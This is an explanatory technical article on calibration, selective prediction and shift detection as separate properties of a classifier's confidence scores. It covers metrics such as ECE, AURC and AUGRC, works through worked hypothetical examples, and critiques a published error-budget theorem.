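# Calibration, selective prediction and shift detection as separate measures of a model's reliability

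## The three properties and how each is measured

Calibration, selective prediction and shift detection are three standards for judging a machine-learning model's confidence scores. A confidence score is any number the model attaches to a prediction that should be higher the more a user can trust that prediction. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Selective prediction depends only on the order of the scores. If wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, the model can withhold its doubtful answers and give the rest. Shift detection depends on whether scores differ between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that do not.

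A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into a dozen diagnoses illustrates the three properties. A doctor who reads "melanoma, 70 percent" wants to know whether about 70 in 100 such patients have melanoma, which is a question of calibration. A clinic that lets the software handle easy cases and passes the rest to a dermatologist needs good selective prediction. It cares much less about the percentages than about whether the software passes on the cases it would get wrong. The clinic also needs shift detection, because if someone uploads a photograph of a condition outside the dozen, or of something other than a skin lesion, every diagnosis the classifier can give is wrong. The clinic then needs a warning that the photograph is unlike the training data.

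A model can be perfect at calibration, selective prediction or shift detection and still fail at the other two, because each metric computes something different.

### Softmax confidence

A neural network that classifies inputs computes one raw number, a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits z(1), …, z(K) into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

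The network predicts the class with the largest probability p(k). That probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the most common confidence score. If the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.84.

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a small change in one can noticeably change the confidence. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5 increases the confidence from 0.84 to 0.94. The probabilities also always add up to one over the known classes, so the output has no value for "none of these". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 percent. They concluded that softmax probabilities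 are misleading if taken at face value. They also found that wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data tend to get lower probabilities than right answers, so the probabilities are useful for comparing predictions.

A model's confidence scores can be accurate at face value but poorly ordered, or the reverse, because it is easy to change one property and leave the other mostly alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the name temperature scaling to dividing all of a model's logits by one fitted number. Dividing the logits above by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63 without changing the predicted class.

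Many scores other than maximum softmax probability can measure a model's confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the entropy of the probabilities, the largest raw logit and an "energy" computed from all the logits. These scores can rank predictions well, but they are not probabilities (a logit can be 9, for example), so calibration can be measured only after converting them into probabilities. A language model can also state its confidence as a percentage in its answer.

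### Calibration

Weather forecasters worried about calibration long before computer scientists did. Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and the statistician Philip Dawid gave the modern idea its familiar form in 1982: if a forecaster assigns 30 percent to each of many events, about 30 percent of them should happen. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

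P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This condition covers only the class the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the full list of class probabilities must match the frequencies of all the classes. Machine-learning papers mostly use the weaker version because few test sets are large enough to check the stricter one.

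Even the weaker condition resists direct measurement. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and one prediction has no frequency of being right. The usual way out is to pool predictions with similar confidence. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, or bins, and sorts the predictions into them. In each bin b one takes the share of correct predictions, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b). The gaps then go into an average that weights each bin by the number n(b) of predictions in it, out of n in all:

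ECE = Σ over bins of [n(b) / n] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram shows the direction by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin, with an overconfident model falling below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

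ECE is by far the most popular measure of calibration, but it has many faults, most of which come from the bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the standard choice is 15 bins of equal width and that the measured ECE tends to rise with the number of bins. Binning can make the estimate too high or too low. Wide bins can make it too low because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold 50 predictions with confidence 0.92, all of them right, and 50 with confidence 0.98, of which 45 are right. Average confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero, although confidence is off by 0.08 in each group. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates with the standard 15 bins on some datasets and models.

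Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few predictions that chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.8, the share that are correct will differ from 0.8 by almost 0.10 on average. With a thousand predictions, the average difference falls to about 0.01. Since ECE adds up absolute values, these chance gaps don't cancel across bins, and a small test set can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

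*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* finds that estimates are less biased when each bin holds the same number of predictions than when each bin spans the same width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that minimizes it. The number of bins still matters for newer models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of the confidence that language models report in words or numbers, computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the values for 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13 percent in relative terms. The model's stated confidences cluster at a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly can shift many predictions into a different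 bin.

Another criticism of ECE is that it uses only the probability of the predicted class, although a physician, for example, may care a good deal about the second most likely disease. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, compared ECE with a variant that measures calibration within each class separately. They applied both to a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand everyday categories, before and after a common correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the class-by-class version fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. The correction adjusts nearly the same quantity that ECE computes, so ECE overstates how much it improves calibration.

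Nixon and colleagues then used many variants of the metric to rank the same ten models from best to worst calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average rank correlation between the rankings (1 would mean full agreement) was between about 0.43 and 0.62, depending on which design choice the variants shared. On the easy MNIST digits, it was between 0.11 and 0.35. A small difference in ECE under one binning is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

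The Brier score needs no bins. In the form that looks only at the predicted class, it is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

The full Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes over all the classes. Lower is better, and in the binary version a model that outputs 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting it. But the score combines a calibration term with terms that depend on how well the forecasts separate one outcome from another, so a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate while its calibration gets worse. The score also requires probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to raw logits.

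### Selective prediction

C. K. Chow, writing in 1957 about machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. The modern definition, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give it, pairs a classifier h with a function g that assigns a confidence score, and adds a threshold τ:

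output h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ; otherwise abstain.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, lowers selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It is computed by sorting the predictions from most to least confident, accepting them one at a time and recording the error rate so far. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate.

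A clinic that has chosen a threshold needs only one point on the risk-coverage curve, such as a selective risk of 2 percent at 70 percent coverage. Researchers who compare methods without a particular clinic in mind want a single number that summarizes the whole curve, but they disagree about which one to use.

The simplest candidate, correctness AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. (AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.) It is 1 when every correct prediction outranks every wrong one and 0.5 when the scores carry no information. Using only maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93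 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. The MNIST network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86 percent, but its AUROC was still high because most of its right answers scored higher.

Correctness AUROC does not take accuracy into account. A model that is wrong on half its inputs can score a perfect 1, and so can a model that is wrong on one input in a thousand. This makes the metric useful for isolating the quality of the ranking but misleading for choosing which system to install.

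The most widely used summary of the whole curve is the area under it, AURC. For a test set, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, compute it by setting the threshold at each prediction's own score in turn and averaging the selective risks that result:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ over test predictions i of [selective risk with the threshold at the score of i]

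Predictions with equal confidence scores enter the risk-coverage curve together. A lower area under this curve (AURC) is better. If a model's confidence scores are random, its expected AURC equals its error rate, because abstaining at random doesn't change the expected error rate.

AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so a difference in AURC could come from either. Excess AURC is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, a perfect ranking would accept all the correct predictions first, so its selective accuracy would be 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this ideal curve and the actual one the selective classification gap, and excess AURC is the area of that gap. At 80 percent accuracy, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.021, because it has to accept errors once coverage exceeds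 80 percent. Excess AURC subtracts this amount.

Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to remove that dependence. If two models have random confidence scores, both rank their answers equally badly, with a correctness AUROC of 0.5. Their excess AURC is −a × ln(a), where a is accuracy, which gives 0.179 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.049 at 95 percent. The more accurate model therefore appears to rank its errors almost four times better, even though both rankings are random.

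A less obvious flaw concerns how much each error counts. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, proved that AURC is an ordinary error rate with weights. If an error has a higher confidence score than a fraction G of all predictions, its weight is

−ln(1 − G)

The weights average 1 over all predictions, but they are very uneven. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9, and the weights have no upper limit. Errors near the top weigh more because selective risk is divided by the number of cases the model answers. If it answers only its ten most confident cases, one mistake makes the risk 10%. The usual estimate of AURC is also biased in general on finite test sets, but Zhou and colleagues show that it converges quickly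 as the sample grows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that these weights make AURC unfit for comparing methods. For example, suppose two models each make 20 predictions, two of them wrong. One model's errors rank first and last in confidence, and the other's rank tenth and eleventh. Both models have an accuracy of 90 percent and a correctness AUROC of 0.5, but their AURCs are 0.182 and 0.072 respectively. Traub and colleagues construct a similar example in which AURC improves even though accuracy and correctness AUROC both get worse, and they found the same thing in real data. On CIFAR-10 they compared two confidence scores, one from a network with a trained "reservation" output and one from averaging repeated runs of a network with random parts switched off. The network with the reservation output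 had higher accuracy and a better ranking but a worse AURC. This was due to a handful of confident errors, out of 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their replacement changes the denominator. Where selective risk divides the accepted errors by the accepted predictions, the generalized risk divides them by all predictions:

generalized risk = (number of errors that the model lets through) / n

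The area under this new curve is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. An error at rank fraction G now has weight G, so a confident error counts more than a doubtful one but never more than twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC runs from 0 to 0.5, lower is better, and it depends on accuracy and correctness AUROC by a formula short enough to use on the back of an envelope:

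AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

It equals half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. Raising accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers it. It is 0.05 for both of the models with 20 predictions.

Choosing between AURC and AUGRC can change which confidence scores rank best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and repeated the ranking on 500 resamples of each test set to rule out chance. The three best by AUGRC differed from the three best by AURC on five of the datasets.

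AUGRC is the better default for comparing whole systems, though critics somewhat overstate the case against AURC. A service that intends to answer only its surest 1 percent of cases has good reason to avoid confident errors, and AURC's steep weights on them are about right for that use. But AURC gives that narrow setting as much weight as any other one-percent slice of coverage. AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking by design. A model with 80 percent accuracy and a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of 0.02, as does a model with 96 percent accuracy and random confidence scores. Testing whether a method improved the ranking rather than the classifier therefore still requires correctness AUROC, reported alongside accuracy.

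### Shift detection

Statisticians looked for anomalies in data long before neural networks, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate it for deep networks. They treated one existing dataset as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution. Their paper also used maximum softmax probability to detect both a classifier's errors and out-of-distribution inputs, which is one reason the two tasks have been easy to confuse since.

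"Out of distribution" covers very different kinds of change, which *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a classifier trained to identify dog breeds from photographs. A photograph of a coyote is a semantic shift because it belongs to none of the classes, so no answer can be right. A drawing of a dog is a covariate shift because the input looks different but the relation between input and label still holds, so a right answer exists and the model may well give it. If the new photographs contain only terriers, each picture is of a familiar kind but the mix has changed, which the paper calls a subpopulation shift.

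Flagging the coyote is a success by any standard, but flagging the drawing may only withhold a correct answer. Like most of the field, Zhu and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" only for semantic shift, though they note that broader definitions include covariate shift. Terms also differ between older and newer papers, and detecting unknown classes is often called "open-set recognition". Readers therefore need to know which kind of shift a paper tested before they can interpret its claim to detect shift.

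Shift detectors can judge either single inputs or batches. Single-input detection gives each photograph a familiarity score and flags it if the score falls below a threshold. Batch detection compares a whole collection, such as a week of photographs, with the training data, usually using a statistical test. Suppose a new camera raises average brightness by a tenth of a standard deviation. Brightness would barely distinguish a new photograph from an old one, with an AUROC of about 0.53, but the average over a thousand photographs would shift by more than three standard errors, which rarely happens by chance. In the terrier example, only batch detection can find the change, because no single photograph of a terrier is unusual. However, batch detection can't identify which patient's result a doctor should distrust.

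The usual metric for single inputs is shift AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen shifted one. It is calculated in the same way as correctness AUROC but compares familiar with shifted inputs instead of right with wrong answers, so a paper that reports "AUROC" needs to specify which one. The other common metric is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 percent true positives. This is the share of shifted inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. FPR95 describes a setting that someone might use in practice, but it depends on the small share of familiar inputs with the lowest scores, because they determine where the threshold falls.

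Both numbers depend heavily on the shifted inputs that the experimenter happened to choose. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one MNIST digit classifier, with one score, against five sorts of foreign image:

| Foreign images shown to the digit classifier | Shift AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 99 |
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 96 |
| Black-and-white photographs | 95 |
| Gaussian random noise | 90 |
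| Typeface letters | 85 |

The classifier is the same in every row. One kind of noise ranks at the top and another near the bottom, so noise is not always easier to detect than realistic images. The spread was wider in language. A part-of-speech tagging network trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached a shift AUROC of 80 percent against tweets but only 61 percent against weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. A shift AUROC therefore applies to a particular pair of datasets, and no benchmark average guarantees any level of performance on the inputs a deployed model will receive.

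Shift AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common shifted inputs are (the base rate), but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one input in a thousand is shifted and a detector has an FPR95 of 20 percent, a respectable figure. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 shifted ones and 4,995 unshifted ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are correct. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does depend on the base rate, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC.

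### Three models that each get one thing right

Three hypothetical models each classify 100 familiar inputs and get 80 right. Each is then given 100 inputs from classes it never learned, so any answer it gives is wrong. The models differ only in their confidence.

Model A outputs a score of 0.80 on every input. On familiar inputs, Model B outputs 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, and it outputs 0.99 on every unknown input. Model C outputs 0.95 on every familiar input and 0.50 on every unknown one. All the metrics in the table except shift AUROC and FPR95 use only the familiar inputs. ECE groups predictions by their exact score, and AUGRC is calculated with the formula above.

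| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar inputs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Shift AUROC | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| FPR95 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone make a decision about a particular input. It is like a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains four days out of five. The forecast is accurate on average, but it doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

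Model B is badly overconfident about its mistakes. Its 20 errors have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0, so they contribute 0.19 to its ECE, while the 80 correct answers contribute 0.008. But a confidence threshold of 0.97 separates all the correct answers from the errors, so its selective risk at 80 percent coverage is zero. Its confidence is worse than chance at detecting inputs from unknown classes. These inputs receive the same confidence as the 80 correct answers and higher confidence than the 20 errors, which gives a shift AUROC of 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40.

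Even this small example shows the metrics' known faults. With 10 or 15 equal-width bins, model B's two scores share the top bin, the gaps partly cancel and its ECE drops to 0.182. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.95 separates the scores and ECE returns to 0.198. Model B's AURC is 0.04, when a perfect ranking without ties would give about 0.02, only because its 20 errors share one score and enter the curve together. The Brier score ranks model A first, although a clinic with a dermatologist on call would want model B.

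Model C is overconfident on familiar inputs and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It does notice every foreign input.

In use, all 200 inputs would arrive in one mixed stream. With its threshold at 0.97, model B answers 180 of them and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 56 percent, even though its correctness AUROC is perfect. Model C, with a threshold of 0.90, answers only the 100 familiar inputs and gets 20 wrong. Model A can either answer every input, with an error rate of 60 percent, or answer none.

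Model A is no longer well calibrated on the mixture either. Its confidence is still 0.80, but its accuracy is now 0.40, so its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.40. Model C is now the best calibrated of the three, with an ECE of 0.325. Its outputs are the same as before and only the population has changed, but ECE depends on both the model and the inputs used to measure it.

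## Why one property does not guarantee another

Of the three hypothetical models, only model B gives confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, yet model A has a better Brier score than model B.

### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the predictions into groups that share exactly the same confidence. Group g holds a share w(g) of the predictions and has confidence s(g) and accuracy a(g), while a is the accuracy over all predictions. Each outcome y is either 1 or 0, so the mean of (s(g) − y)² within a group is

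[s(g) − a(g)]² + a(g) × [1 − a(g)]

The squared bracket is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The rest is the variance of the outcomes in the group, which no choice of s(g) can change. The average variance within groups equals the total variance, a(1 − a), minus the variance between groups. Averaging over all the groups therefore gives

Brier score = Σ w(g) × [s(g) − a(g)]² − Σ w(g) × [a(g) − a]² + a × (1 − a)

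The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973, and forecasters call the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is an error despite its name, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs from one confidence level to another, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for all three models.

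| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| Model C | 0.023 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.183 |

Model B has the highest possible resolution, which completely cancels the uncertainty term. Its whole Brier score therefore comes from poor calibration, almost all of it from the 20 errors at a confidence of 0.95, which contribute 0.20 × 0.95² = 0.1805. Recalibrating model B by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0 reduces its score to zero. Recalibration cannot improve model A, which has only one confidence value. Model C also has only one confidence value on familiar inputs, so recalibration can at best make it match model A there.

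Resolution is similar to ranking, but it doesn't depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher confidence. If model B gave 0.95 to its right answers and 0.99 to its wrong ones, its correctness AUROC would drop from 1 to 0, but its resolution would stay at 0.160 and its Brier score would rise only from 0.181 to 0.198. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that a score can discriminate well and still rank wrong answers above right ones.

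Calibration rules out that reversal. A calibrated model's more confident groups are more accurate by definition, so its correctness AUROC cannot be below 0.5. But calibration does not guarantee an AUROC above 0.5, and model A's is 0.5.

### Grouping loss

Resolution measures differences between groups of inputs with the same confidence, but not differences within each group. Two inputs with the same confidence can have very different chances of being answered correctly, and the grouping loss is the added loss from treating them alike.

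Let q(x) be the true probability that the model's answer to input x is right, s the confidence it gives that answer, and a(s) the accuracy over all inputs with confidence s. Zhu and colleagues state the split for proper scoring rules in general. For the Brier score of the predicted class it becomes

expected Brier score = E[(s − a(s))²] + E[(a(s) − q(x))²] + E[q(x) × (1 − q(x))]

These terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss comes from randomness in the label that remains even when everything about the input is known.

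Model A's score of 0.160 is consistent with two different situations. Its 20 errors might all be on blurred photographs, with q(x) = 0 for those and q(x) = 1 for the sharp ones. Then the grouping loss is 0.160, the irreducible loss is zero, and a score that measured blur would rank the answers perfectly. Alternatively, each of the 100 answers might have had an 80 percent chance of being right. Then the grouping loss is zero and no score could do better. The confidence scores and labels are the same in both situations, so ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are too. Telling the situations apart requires other information, such as the images themselves or several independent labels for each one.

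Training for calibration can damage a ranking by raising grouping loss even as it lowers calibration loss. Zhu and colleagues argue that popular methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all examples together, which erases information about which examples are hard.

### Recalibration and the order of the scores

Many corrections leave the model alone and only convert its confidence scores into better ones. If the conversion φ is strictly increasing, then

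s(x) ≥ τ exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(τ)

A clinic that used a threshold of τ before the correction can use φ(τ) afterwards, and the software will answer for the same patients. This holds at every threshold, so the risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and correctness AUROC don't change. If the clinic also uses the score to detect shift, the shift AUROC doesn't change either. But a strictly increasing conversion can lower model B's ECE to zero, or raise it to nearly 0.80 by squeezing all its scores towards zero, and the model ranks its answers perfectly in both cases.

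Only a strictly increasing correction is guaranteed to preserve the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot name isotonic regression and histogram binning as corrections that preserve the order and so leave the accepted set unchanged. But isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so both give the same value to inputs that had different scores. With ten equal bins, all of model B's predictions on familiar inputs fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where accuracy is 0.80. Histogram binning therefore gives them all a confidence of 0.80, which turns model B into model A. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.181 to 0.160, but correctness AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective prediction for this reason.

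Temperature scaling is a less obvious exception. It never changes the predicted class, but dividing the logits by a number T can change the order of confidence between two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0, 0) | 0.624 | 0.477 |
| (0.3, 0, −20) | 0.574 | 0.537 |

The input with logits (1.2, 0, 0) has two rival classes at some distance from the top class. The input with logits (0.3, 0, −20) has one close rival, and its remaining class is out of the running. A higher temperature brings distant rivals closer, which costs more confidence when there are two of them. Rabanser and Papernot write the confidence at temperature T as

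s = 1 / [1 + Σ over rival classes of exp(−gap / T)]

where each gap is the top logit minus the rival's logit. Two inputs change places at a temperature where their sums are equal, which for this pair is about 1.30. With only two classes there is only one rival, so confidence always rises with the gap and temperature scaling can't reorder anything.

When two such curves cross, the order changes and stays changed at higher temperatures. For the pair in the table, it is reversed at every temperature above 1.30. This weakens Rabanser and Papernot's argument that swaps should be very rare because the curves cross only at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. How often real inputs swap has to be measured. In their experiments, temperature scaling left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged, which supports a modest estimate.

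### A bound on the gap to a perfect ranking

If recalibration does little for selective prediction, it would help to know what else keeps a model from the ideal risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot offer an error budget. For a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, let p₁(x) be the true probability of class 1 and q(x), as before, the true probability that the model's answer is right. Let A be the set of inputs that the model accepts at coverage c, and A* the equally large set of inputs with the highest q(x). Their theorem puts the selective classification gap at no more than the sum of three terms:

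- Bayes noise: the average over A of 1 − max(p₁, 1 − p₁), the error rate of the best possible classifier;
- approximation error: the average over A of |q − p₁|, which is meant to capture how far the classifier falls short of the best one;
- ranking error: the average of q over A* minus its average over A.

A further allowance for finite test data shrinks as the test set grows, and another covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

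The approximation term does not work as intended, because it can be zero however bad the classifier is. For example, a classifier that always predicts class 1 is right with probability p₁(x), so q equals p₁ everywhere and the term is zero.

Suppose class 1 has a true probability of 0.4 for every input and coverage is 0.4. The classifier is right 40 percent of the time, so the ideal accuracy at this coverage is 1. The actual accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. The Bayes noise is 0.4, the approximation error is zero, and the ranking error is zero because the classifier is equally likely to be right on every input. The theorem therefore limits the gap to at most 0.4, so it is false as stated in the October 2025 version.

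The term is odd because it changes when the classes are renamed, even though the problem is otherwise the same. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same classifier now always predicts 0, q is still 0.4 and p₁ is 0.6. The approximation error becomes 0.2, the total rises to 0.6 and the bound holds.

The longer proof in the appendix does not fix this. It starts from the claim that the share of inputs on which the classifier is certain to be right is at least as large as its accuracy, but in the example that share is zero and the accuracy is 0.4. A later step introduces a term for both approximation error and Bayes noise, defined as the average over A of the difference between q and an indicator for correct answers. But q is by definition the average of that indicator, so the term is always zero and can't account for either kind of error.

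The bound holds, but becomes trivial, if approximation error is instead defined as how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible one, which is the average over A of max(p₁, 1 − p₁) − q. In the example this is 0.2. Bayes noise plus this approximation error equals the error rate on the accepted inputs, and the gap can never exceed that error rate because no ranking has an accuracy above 1.

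A more useful statement needs no bound at all. Adding and subtracting the average of q over A* splits the gap exactly:

gap = [ideal accuracy − average of q over A*] + ranking error

Neither part can be negative. The bracketed part is what remains even if the model ranks its inputs by their true probability of a correct answer. In the example, it accounts for the whole 0.6, because the ideal curve is calculated as if we knew how each coin would land.

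In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, which includes this work, Rabanser (2025) says the error budget explains why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. That conclusion still holds because it follows directly from the fact that a strictly increasing conversion of the scores keeps the inputs in the same order, so the same ones are accepted. The advice to look for scores that use new information about each input, such as disagreement among several networks, also holds, because a fixed classifier's ranking error can fall only if the order changes.

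The budget cannot be used to divide a measured gap among its causes. Rabanser and Papernot tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, on the exam questions of MMLU. Its excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to noise in the labels. But a model presumably also gets more of the noisy questions wrong, and excess AURC depends on accuracy. A model with random confidence scores and 60 percent accuracy would have an excess AURC of 0.31 even if the labels had no noise.

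### When to abstain and when to raise an alarm

Ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks because the best scoring rule for each is different, even though both require low scores for inputs on which the model can't be trusted.

Chow's question, when a machine should decline to answer, has a short solution. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost d. Answering input x with class y costs 1 − P(y | x) on average, so the best answer is the most probable class, and giving it is at least as good as abstaining when

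max over y of P(y | x) ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.1, the model should answer if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. With two classes and d above 0.5, it should never abstain, because even a random guess is right half the time.

For detecting outliers, suppose that a share π of the inputs is familiar, and that flagging a familiar input and accepting an outlier each cost 1. By Bayes' rule, input x is more likely to be familiar than not when π × p(x | familiar) exceeds (1 − π) × p(x | outlier). The best detector therefore accepts x when

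p(x | familiar) / p(x | outlier) > (1 − π) / π

Chow's rule uses only the probabilities of the classes given the input, while the density-ratio rule uses only how common such inputs are. Zhu and colleagues compare the two rules to explain why methods built for detecting outliers are often bad at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

In a one-dimensional example of this conflict, two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 and 2. Outliers are spread evenly between −20 and 20, and half of all inputs are outliers, so the detector accepts any input with a density ratio above 1. Abstaining incurs a loss of 0.1.

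| Input | Probability of the likelier class | Chow's rule | Density ratio | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.50 | abstain | 2.16 | accept |
| x = 2 | 0.9997 | answer | 7.98 | accept |
| x = 10 | above 0.9999 | answer | about 10⁻¹³ | flag |

At x = 0 the input is quite ordinary but could belong to either class. At x = 10 the input is unlike anything in the training data, but if it came from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from the one centred on 2.

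Chow's rule abstains when x is between about −0.55 and 0.55, and the detector raises an alarm when x is below about −4.04 or above about 4.04, so no input triggers both. Abstaining on 6.8 percent of the familiar inputs lowers the error rate on those answered from 2.3 to about 0.6 percent, but the rule abstains on only 3 percent of the outliers. The detector flags 80 percent of the outliers but none of the inputs around zero, where the classification is doubtful.

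Whether the two rejection regions overlap depends on how far apart the classes are. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, the detector also rejects inputs in the low-density region between the classes, and they use this overlap to explain why maximum softmax probability is a decent baseline for both tasks. In the example above, familiar inputs are too common between the classes for the regions to overlap. Moving the centres out to −2.5 and 2.5 lowers the density of familiar inputs at x = 0 from 0.054 to 0.018, below the outliers' 0.025, so both rules then reject that input.

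Moving the classes closer together makes the conflict total. With centres at −0.5 and 0.5, familiar inputs are most common at exactly x = 0, where the two classes are impossible to tell apart. Going outwards from zero, the classification becomes more certain and the inputs become rarer. The best score for ranking errors and the best score for detecting outliers then put all inputs in exactly opposite orders:

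| Score | Correctness AUROC | Shift AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the likelier class | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Density of familiar inputs | 0.34 | 0.96 |

Neither score has any estimation error, and each is the best possible for its purpose, so better training or more data would not remove the conflict.

A system that receives familiar inputs and outliers in one stream can combine the two. An answer is right only if the input is familiar and the class is correct, so the probability of a right answer is

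P(familiar | x) × max over y of P(y | x, familiar)

With the centres back at −2 and 2, the product is 0.34 at x = 0, 0.89 at x = 2 and practically zero at x = 10. Applying Chow's rule to this product handles both kinds of failure. But P(familiar | x) depends on where the outliers lie and how common they are, and a developer with only familiar training data knows neither.

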